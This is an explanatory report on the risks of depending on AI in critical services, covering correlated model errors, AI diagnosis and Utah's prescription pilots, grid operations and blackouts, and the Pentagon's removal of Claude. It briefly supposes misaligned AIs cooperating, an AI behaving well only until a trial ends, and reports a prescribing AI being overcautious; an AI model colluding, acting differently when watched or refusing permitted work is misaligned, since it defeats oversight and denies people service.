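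*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer is likely to mislead any model. The models tested are also old by now.

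Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, again older ones, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. That probably overstates how far the models share flaws, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

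Tests of computer code are more relevant to infrastructure, because engineers have long tried to make critical software safer by running several versions and taking a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. They discarded the roughly 40% of programs that failed a few basic tests. Among the rest, they put the average reliability of a single program at 88%, and a vote among five raised this to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised reliability by about seven percentage points, so it achieved 44% of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, it achieved only 24%. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, which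 is discouraging for services that most need a backup in extreme conditions.

Voting can still be worthwhile. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a famous 1986 experiment in which student programmers separately wrote software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. AI agents using models from several companies wrote 48 working versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. But a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

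The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times, because two sound programs outvoted a bad one. The remaining failures were mostly shared, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters make. Many agents had taken the same shortcut, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. The students in 1986 had also failed together far more often than expected by chance, so a mixed team of humans is not fully independent either.

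A buyer who combines several models can reduce wrong majority answers by choosing models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models from 20 suppliers and measured how differently each pair constructed its answers to open-ended questions. The groups of five that differed most gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 test questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, a reduction of about 10%. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because the available models varied so little, and suspect that companies train their models on similar data in similar ways.

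It is unclear whether better models will make this problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways. None of these studies tested AI running a network, and they provide little evidence about superintelligent AI. Superintelligent systems might make too few ordinary mistakes for shared errors to matter. But if two of them were misaligned, they could cooperate, and having a second supplier would then offer little protection.

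A telecoms company can get a more independent backup by keeping one that works differently, such as fixed-rule software with staff who know how to run it. Both have faults, as Rogers and AWS found, but these are unlikely to match the AI's. The backup would also be worse at the job. A company that switched to it during a storm could not make 30,000 antenna adjustments and would have to decide which customers to keep connected.

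## Medicine and AI that diagnoses and prescribes

The case for handing decisions to AI is strongest in medicine. Doctors misdiagnose many patients, and researchers can compare how often a doctor and an AI are right about the same cases. In several of these comparisons, the AI was right far more often. None of the systems is close to superintelligent, although Microsoft, which built one of the best, calls its goal "medical superintelligence".

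### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, has AI models act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and choose the next test.

The experiment imitates a consultation. The AI or a human doctor reads a few lines about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with an estimated cost. A separate AI holds the full record and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. The researchers then compare the diagnosis with the one in the record.

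On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while generalist doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that an earlier version of the AI solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the doctors' rate, but those doctors had no books or internet. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* also questioned whether a system tested on rare diseases would recognise common ones. The new study partly addresses both objections, and the AI's lead in it is smaller but still very large, at a factor of 2.3 on the hard cases and 1.7 on the emergency cases.

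The comparison is still somewhat unfair to hospitals. Citing TechCrunch, 박 (2026) points out in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that a real hospital would give such difficult cases to specialists or a team.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. In the simulation, every question gets a clear answer, while a real patient may be confused, forget a symptom or get worse before test results arrive. The journal also picks cases that are puzzling and have a definite answer. Many real patients have nothing serious, and a good doctor sends them home without ordering a long series of tests.

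The accuracy of an AI diagnosis can depend heavily on how clearly the case is described. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public in Britain. AI models that read the scenarios directly named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who described the same scenarios to the models in their own words named one less than 35% of the time. The models tested are now old, and newer ones probably ask better questions. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, on a study with real patients.

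Good evidence from real patients exists for narrower tasks. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI sorted the scans and sent the low-risk ones to a single radiologist. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial supports using AI to assist them but does not show what would happen without them.

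### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, an AI run by a company called Doctronic has been allowed to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. It handles about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, answers some questions and pays $4. The AI can renew a clinician's existing prescription for up to 90 days at a time, but it cannot change the dose or renew controlled substances.

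Physician review loosens in three phases, which Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes:

1. A physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. This covers the first 250 requests in each group of medicines.
2. The AI sends the next 1,000 to the pharmacy itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. The AI works alone unless its rules tell it to call a clinician. Physicians check a random sample, about 10% according to the law firm alert Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

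In the second phase, the AI acts autonomously, because a physician who finds a mistake has to stop a prescription that has already gone out. Pharmacists can still refer a doubtful renewal to one of the company's physicians.

The state originally planned to count the 250 across all medicines. It now counts them separately for each group, which is an improvement because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence about asthma inhalers. The state also removed two drugs from the list, the heart-rhythm medicine flecainide and the sedative butalbital.

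Utah is moving slowly. Nonalgorithmic cites company data, obtained by local reporters, showing 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached the second phase by then.

Doctronic says that its AI agreed with human doctors 97% of the time, that the disagreements posed "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, and that no patient was harmed. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the service helped patients.

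These early results are good, but the sample is small. Even if all 600 renewals had gone well, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200, by the same rule of thumb that applies to the FAA's rerouted flights. Utah officials added in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the state's medical board, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the AI tended to be overcautious. Overcaution may partly explain why it completed so few requests.

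### New prescriptions for acne

Renewing a prescription relies on a clinician's earlier diagnosis, but in October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health diagnoses acne and starts treatment without one. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that adults send photographs of their face and answer structured questions, and the AI can choose only from a list of approved treatments that patients put on their skin. It cannot treat severe acne, and the state also excludes patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

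A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a different schedule for such pilots in general. Under that schedule, two physicians approve each prescription at first, then review becomes weekly and finally monthly. It also requires physicians and the AI to agree at least 95% of the time before review loosens.

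Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations before the launch. The pilot is too new to have produced much other evidence. Acne cream is a sensible place to start, because a wrong choice usually causes irritation that stops when the patient stops using the cream. Doctronic's chief executive sees other low-risk candidates, such as medicines for strep throat, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

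If a serious injury or system failure occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription. This is a proper fallback, and it is easy to provide for a few hundred patients. But suppose, using invented numbers, that a widely used AI issued 30,000 prescriptions a day and a physician needed two minutes to check each one. Full review would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 125 physicians working full time. A company that employed only ten physicians to save money could not review them all.

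### Who approved the pilots and who is liable

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign the agreement, which for prescriptions is the Division of Professional Licensing. A first agreement lasts up to 12 months. The state can extend it twice and can end a pilot at any time for any reason.

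The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of Doctronic's pilot only after the launch, and asked the state to suspend it immediately. Its main medical argument was that a doctor renewing a prescription is supposed to ask whether the medicine still works, check for side effects and notice new drug interactions, and that a patient who skips this review may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

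The next day, state officials refused to suspend the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that the AI must ask the same questions as a doctor, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The physician's approval was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it will stop applying as the pilot advances. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

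In its proposal to the state, Doctronic also says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is true, the fair comparison is between the AI and a doctor who works this way. The company also points out that nearly every county in Utah has at least some areas that are short of primary care doctors.

Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. But in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber when they relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient. The physician is still accountable in court, but less accountable to the division, which could take away their licence. This promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance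 that licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched".

Injured patients can still sue. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the health law scholar Michelle Mello noticed a disclaimer of liability for harm in Doctronic's terms of service. Utah then had the terms revised. Its later contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Companies must also carry insurance against such claims.

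Utah cannot waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the renewal pilot might violate it, because the AI may be a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration approval. The agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen has joined the medical board in calling for a suspension.

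### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything suspicious.

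Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in some colonoscopies but not others in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

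The likely explanation is that doctors who had got used to the box looked less carefully without it. But the study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The clinics did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 counting both those with AI and those without, and rushed doctors find less. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences between the two groups.

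Another figure from the study suggests that deskilling was not the whole cause. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before it was introduced. In 44 randomised trials elsewhere, AI raised the average rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. It seems more likely that busier clinics or different patients lowered the Polish rates both with and without AI than that AI made the doctors worse even while they were using it. Some deskilling probably occurred, but it may account for less than the full drop of six percentage points.

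AI can also help clinicians learn. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, studied a tool that alerts clinicians only when it detects a likely mistake in their notes. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Over time, their first drafts, written before any AI feedback, also triggered fewer serious warnings, which suggests that they were learning. It may matter that the Kenyan clinicians had to commit to a judgment before getting the AI's feedback, whereas the Polish doctors got the AI's answer while they were still looking.

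### Do doctors catch the AI's mistakes?

Utah's safeguards depend on physicians noticing when the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a frontier model of the time. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who received sound advice.

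Part of that difference is the loss of good advice in three cases. But the doctors also made mistakes by following the AI, even though they were free to ignore it and knew it could be wrong. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) isolated the bias better in an experiment with 28 pathologists, because the participants first gave an estimate on their own. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases a wrong suggestion led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

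Automation bias therefore affects the numbers Utah uses to decide when to loosen review. If a physician sees the AI's recommendation before deciding, 97% agreement partly measures the physician's willingness to agree. The state could largely solve this by having physicians decide a share of cases without seeing the AI's answer. It could also insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

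Adding a doctor does not always make an AI safer. In a 2024 American trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had often disregarded advice that was better than their own judgement. A hospital that requires human approval could lose some of the AI's accuracy and still let some of its errors through.

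### A sepsis alarm that mostly missed sepsis

A company's own figures can be a poor guide to how well a tool will work on a ward. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, sold hospitals a model meant to warn of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The model missed two-thirds of cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why medicine adopts AI slowly.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing at random would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. The model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

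A later study from the same university found a reason for this. When Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only the warnings that came before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection, the model did little better than chance, at 53%. It was apparently picking up signs that doctors were already worried. Such a tool depends on the same skill it is supposed to supplement, and would get worse if doctors stopped looking for sepsis because they trusted its warnings.

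Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, after reviewing evidence about its accuracy. Today's frontier models can also read a doctor's notes and explain a warning, which Epic's original model could not. But hospitals still need to test a tool on their own patients and repeat the test after each update.

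### When a hospital's computers fail

Hospitals already have to cope when a system they rely on fails. Most keep paper forms and a read-only copy of important records for these outages, and staff carry test results between departments by hand.

In October 2020 a cyberattack left the University of Vermont Medical Center without electronic records for about four weeks. The internet-based telephones failed too, so managers bought walkie-talkies. Some younger doctors had never written an order on paper, and older colleagues had to show them how. The hospital stayed open but postponed many treatments.

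When hospitals have to work on paper, care slows and more patients die. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals. The number of patients treated fell by about a fifth in the first week. Among older patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, the share who died rose from roughly three in 100 to four in 100.

Losing a diagnostic AI would be easier in some ways than losing a hospital's computers to a cyberattack, since doctors would keep their records and laboratory results. But paper forms can replace computers only if doctors know what to write on them. If the doctors could no longer diagnose well by themselves, the hospital would need other doctors. During a cyberattack, ambulances take patients to a nearby hospital, but that would be little help if the nearby hospital rented the same AI from the same supplier.

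### Refusing a better system

The colonoscopy figures allow a rough comparison between the benefit of using an AI and the harm of depending on it. Suppose the AI raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the 44 trials, and deskilling lowers detection by six when the AI is off, the full drop measured in Poland. Patients then gain on average if the AI is on for more than 43% of examinations. Hospital software usually works more than 99% of the time, so a clinic that refused the AI to protect its doctors' skills would miss many more adenomas than one that accepted some deskilling.

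The average is a reasonable guide for colonoscopy because the procedure can wait. If the AI fails on Tuesday, the clinic can examine most of its patients the following week. Sepsis can kill within hours, so an emergency department whose staff could no longer recognise it without AI could not wait for the software to be restored. Dependence on AI is therefore much more dangerous in urgent care, even if the AI is equally accurate there.

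Medicine also has a partial way to judge an AI that understands more than its users. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it worked. A hospital could test a superintelligent AI's treatment plans the same way. The trial would detect common harms but could miss a rare one, or a misaligned AI that behaved well until the trial was over.

Clinics can keep their doctors in practice by switching the AI off for some examinations. If they did this for one colonoscopy in ten, and the doctors kept their skill, average adenoma detection would fall by 0.8 percentage points, or about eight patients in every 1,000. Nobody knows whether one in ten is often enough to maintain that skill, and patients might reasonably ask for the AI to be used in their own examinations.

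## Electricity grids

A grid has to match supply to demand every second, so its operators can't postpone this work if their AI fails, whereas a clinic can postpone most of its colonoscopies. Operators track this balance by the grid's frequency, the rate at which its current alternates, which should stay close to 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency falls when people draw more power than the generators supply. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse.

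Texas nearly lost its whole grid this way in February 2021. Record cold put many power stations out of action. It also pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57, according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). Early on 15 February, the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, many more stations could have disconnected automatically. Operators stopped the fall by ordering utilities to cut off customers.

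### From milliseconds to years

Much of the work on a grid has been automated for decades without AI. The time available to act largely determines what people do and where AI has been introduced.

| Time available | Task | Who or what does it now | AI's part so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Disconnect a faulty line | Protective relays with fixed rules | Little or none |
| Seconds | Adjust generators to hold the frequency | Controls in power stations and a signal from the control room's computer | Little or none |
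| About five minutes | Choose which stations produce more or less | Conventional optimisation software, which operators can override | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine |
| Minutes to hours | Respond to faults, reroute power, cut off customers | Operators | Assistants that suggest actions, mostly experimental |
| Days | Schedule power stations and repairs | Operators and planners | Forecasts and paperwork |
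| Years | Decide what to build and connect | Engineers | Faster simulations, mostly in research |

In the two fastest tasks, AI would replace automatic rules rather than human operators. Engineers can check those rules on paper, which they couldn't do with an AI model, and the relays are already fast enough.

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in electricity grids. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes predictions of demand for single neighbourhoods and even single buildings.

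A forecast can affect the grid directly, because the five-minute software can use it to send new targets to power stations without an operator approving each one. If the forecast of demand is too low, the shortage shows up within seconds as a drop in the grid's frequency, and reserve generators make up the difference if there are enough of them.

Some AI already acts autonomously on the grid on a small scale. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, uses machine learning to decide when large batteries charge and when they sell power. Grid operators treat each battery as one supplier among many, so the bigger danger is that a fault in shared software could make hundreds of batteries fail at once.

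### Assistants in the control room

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, uses an AI tool to process outage reports. The tool reads staff notes, applies operating procedures and draws on 30 years of records. Its vendor, OATI, says the tool cut this daily work from six hours to 30 minutes and that people still make all the critical decisions. If that figure is right, staff would have to do an extra five and a half hours of skilled work a day whenever the tool was off.

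Researchers at the US Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory have built GridMind, a team of AI agents that grid operators can question in plain language. One agent works out how to schedule power production, and another simulates hurricanes and looks for equipment that might fail. Language models coordinate the agents and explain the results. GridMind is a decision-support system that only makes recommendations.

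GridMind takes its numbers from established engineering software and verifies them before showing them to the user. This guards well against invented numbers, but the AI could still run the wrong study. An operator who asked whether the grid could survive the loss of a particular line might get a correct answer about a different line. The researchers report consistently correct results, but they tested GridMind on standard grid models, not in a working control room.

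### The Genesis Mission and connection studies

GridMind is linked to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to double American research productivity within a decade with AI and supercomputers. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the programme is funding tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up the study of new connections. The grid projects with the most public detail are for planning and are at an early stage.

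The programme had selected 297 projects across all fields by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. The department warned in its July release, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), that selection did not guarantee funding.

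One of the grid projects, a three-year, $14.2 million effort, aims to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* says the project's main purpose is to work out how the grid could supply large new customers. According to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026), a team led by Arizona State University is developing a tool to pick out the most dangerous of thousands of combinations of weather, demand and new technology.

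Before a data centre or power station connects to the grid, engineers simulate whether it would overload any lines, including when another line is out of service. These studies have become a bottleneck. According to POWER Magazine, 80% to 90% of developers' applications contain errors or gaps. The Energy Department is developing AI agents to help developers correct them first, which could let some studies start up to a year sooner.

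The queue to connect to the grid is especially long in Texas. By June 2026, large customers had asked ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, for 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centres, as Robert Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. That is about five times the Texas grid's August 2023 peak of 85 GW, though developers will surely never build many of these projects. ERCOT is now working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning to improve connection planning, according to Rod Walton (2026) in *Machine Learning Curves*.

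None of these planning tools needs to be able to open a breaker. A bad study could lead a company to build a line that is too small, but engineers would have months or years to check the worst cases with conventional simulations. Operators would have only minutes to check the advice of a tool used during a storm, even if it ran the same model.

### New York's audit of utilities

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. The order only opened an inquiry, though Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit and says that it cites risk in "growing dependency". The first lists were due in mid-November, and by early December the commission had apparently published no findings or recommendations based on them.

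In the order, the regulators worry about hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact), cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness", meaning a tool may stop working well when conditions change. Companies must disclose their policies on AI, and the commission will judge these against widely accepted frameworks. They must also say whether each tool uses generative AI or older machine learning, and report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers but that any new tool brings risks.

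The uses known so far are fairly modest. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, mapping, inspections and spotting faulty equipment early. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images of vegetation, because trees can touch power lines. National Grid has a system for finding spare capacity for large new customers. Utilities also use AI to predict demand and outages. If an outage prediction were wrong during a storm, repair crews might go to the wrong towns and some homes would be without power for longer, but the AI would not have caused the outage.

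A list of the tools a company uses is a weak measure of how much it depends on them. Two companies could report the same outage-prediction software even though only one still had staff who could predict outages from maps and phone calls. Having both work without the software for a day would show the difference. The lists may also miss the state's most important control room, which belongs to the New York Independent System Operator. The operator balances the grid, but it is not a utility and answers mainly to federal regulators.

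### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that the blackout began in Ohio, where a bug had stalled the alarm software in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy at 2.14 p.m. The software contained no AI. The screens stayed on, but no new alarms appeared. The main server failed at 2.41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again.

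Between 3.05 and 3.41, three major lines touched trees and disconnected. Staff at other companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators saw no alarms and did not realise how serious the problem was until about 3.45. At 4.06 a fourth major line disconnected, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread to New York and Ontario. The task force calculated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4.06 could have prevented the spread. That was about 2.5% of the demand that eventually lost power.

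The operators had the authority and equipment to do this, but they thought that a screen showing no alarms meant the grid was healthy. Kroposki's slides show that even ordinary weather can set off a great many alarms, which is a good reason to have AI sort and summarise them. But if the AI left out the important one, its summary could mislead operators in the same way, by making the grid look healthy.

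After the 2003 blackout, Congress made the industry's voluntary reliability standards compulsory, with fines for breaking them. Companies must now keep trees away from major lines and use certified operators, who must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. A later standard requires a monitor that warns operators when the alarm software fails. This would detect a repeat of the 2003 software failure, but probably not an AI that was still running and writing bad summaries. Operators could catch some of those summaries by comparing them with the full list of alarms.

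### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators therefore begin with the few that can start alone, mainly hydroelectric dams and gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. This is called a black start, and it usually goes like this:

1. Operators open breakers to divide the dead grid into sections, so that the first station does not have to supply everyone at once.
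2. The first station sends power along a single line to a larger station, which uses it to start.
3. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks and raise generation to match. If a block is too big, the section can collapse, and they have to begin again. Demand is hard to predict at this point because every refrigerator and heater comes on together.
4. Operators match the frequency and timing of two neighbouring sections and then join them.

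A grid can also draw power from neighbouring grids that are still working. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, Spain's operators used hydroelectric stations and the lines to France and Morocco to restore the country's transmission network in about 16 hours. Many mobile phone masts stopped working during the day as their batteries ran down. Operators and the staff at substations therefore need telephones or radios with their own power supply.

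### An AI that needs the grid it runs

An AI in a data centre needs electricity, so a grid that could not restart without its AI might be impossible to restart after a blackout. Backup generators would help until their fuel ran out, hypothetically after 24 hours. The AI could then direct all of a 16-hour restart. If storm damage stretched the restart to 40 hours and no fuel truck arrived, the AI would stop partway, and people who had never restarted the grid without it would have to finish. The control room could lose contact with the AI much sooner if the network between it and the data centre had only four hours of battery power.

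Reconnecting the data centre early would create another problem, because operators want to start with small blocks of demand and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city.

A similar loop occurred in Texas in 2021. When utilities cut off customers to save the grid, they also cut power to some gas wells and compressors whose owners had not registered them as critical. This reduced the fuel supply to power stations that were already short of gas. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that the department now uses AI to model how critical systems depend on one another. Such models might reveal these loops before they cause a blackout, provided that the models include the AI and its data centres.

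With present AI, a grid company could avoid most of the power problem by keeping its own copy of the model instead of renting one over the internet. A capable model can run on a single server that draws about ten kilowatts, which a control room's own generator could easily supply. Nobody knows how much power a superintelligent AI would need, and its hardware might not fit in a control room. A local copy would not help if the staff suspected that the AI had caused the blackout, since they would have to restart the grid without it.

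A grid would therefore need relays, stations that can start alone, radios, a copy of the restart plan and enough people who have practised it, all independent of any AI. American standards already require companies to have a restart plan and to test those stations at least every three years. Substations also need switches that people can work by hand. In December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian power companies and opened breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, although their control computers were still not working properly.

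## Military systems and the attempt to remove an AI supplier

In 2026 the US Defense Department spent seven months removing Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model, from its classified systems during a military campaign against Iran. Claude is not superintelligent, but this is the clearest public case of a large organisation removing an AI it relied on. Official lists of critical infrastructure usually include the companies that supply the armed forces but not the forces themselves. Like a power grid's control room, though, a military intelligence system has to work around the clock, and its failure can kill people.

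### What the military used Claude for

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Much of the work took place inside Maven, a Palantir system that analyses classified data for commanders. Capital Brief, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, helped find and rank targets in Iran. Claude sorted satellite images and drone footage for analysts, according to 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026), which recounts BBC reporting. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the military had also used Claude in the operation to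 capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

As far as is publicly known, the AI supported decisions, and officers chose what to attack. But an analyst who sees only the images an AI picked out cannot easily tell what it missed.

### What each side demanded

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions.

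Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The department replied that limits on the military should come from the law and the government, not from a supplier. It would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot plan with confidence if a supplier of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable, since a commander who is unsure whether a contract permits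 something may hesitate at a bad moment.

Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception. If so, that would have been a poor arrangement for a military under attack. Amodei said the restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond those restrictions.

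On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would either exclude the company as a national security risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude, on the grounds that national security required it. Anthropic refused.

### Seven months to remove it

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but he gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to do so. A department memo dated 5 March set a 180-day limit, which ran out at the start of September.

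Some civilian agencies acted within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop using Claude, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to have a list of these beforehand, which is a good argument for inventories like the one New York's regulators want from utilities.

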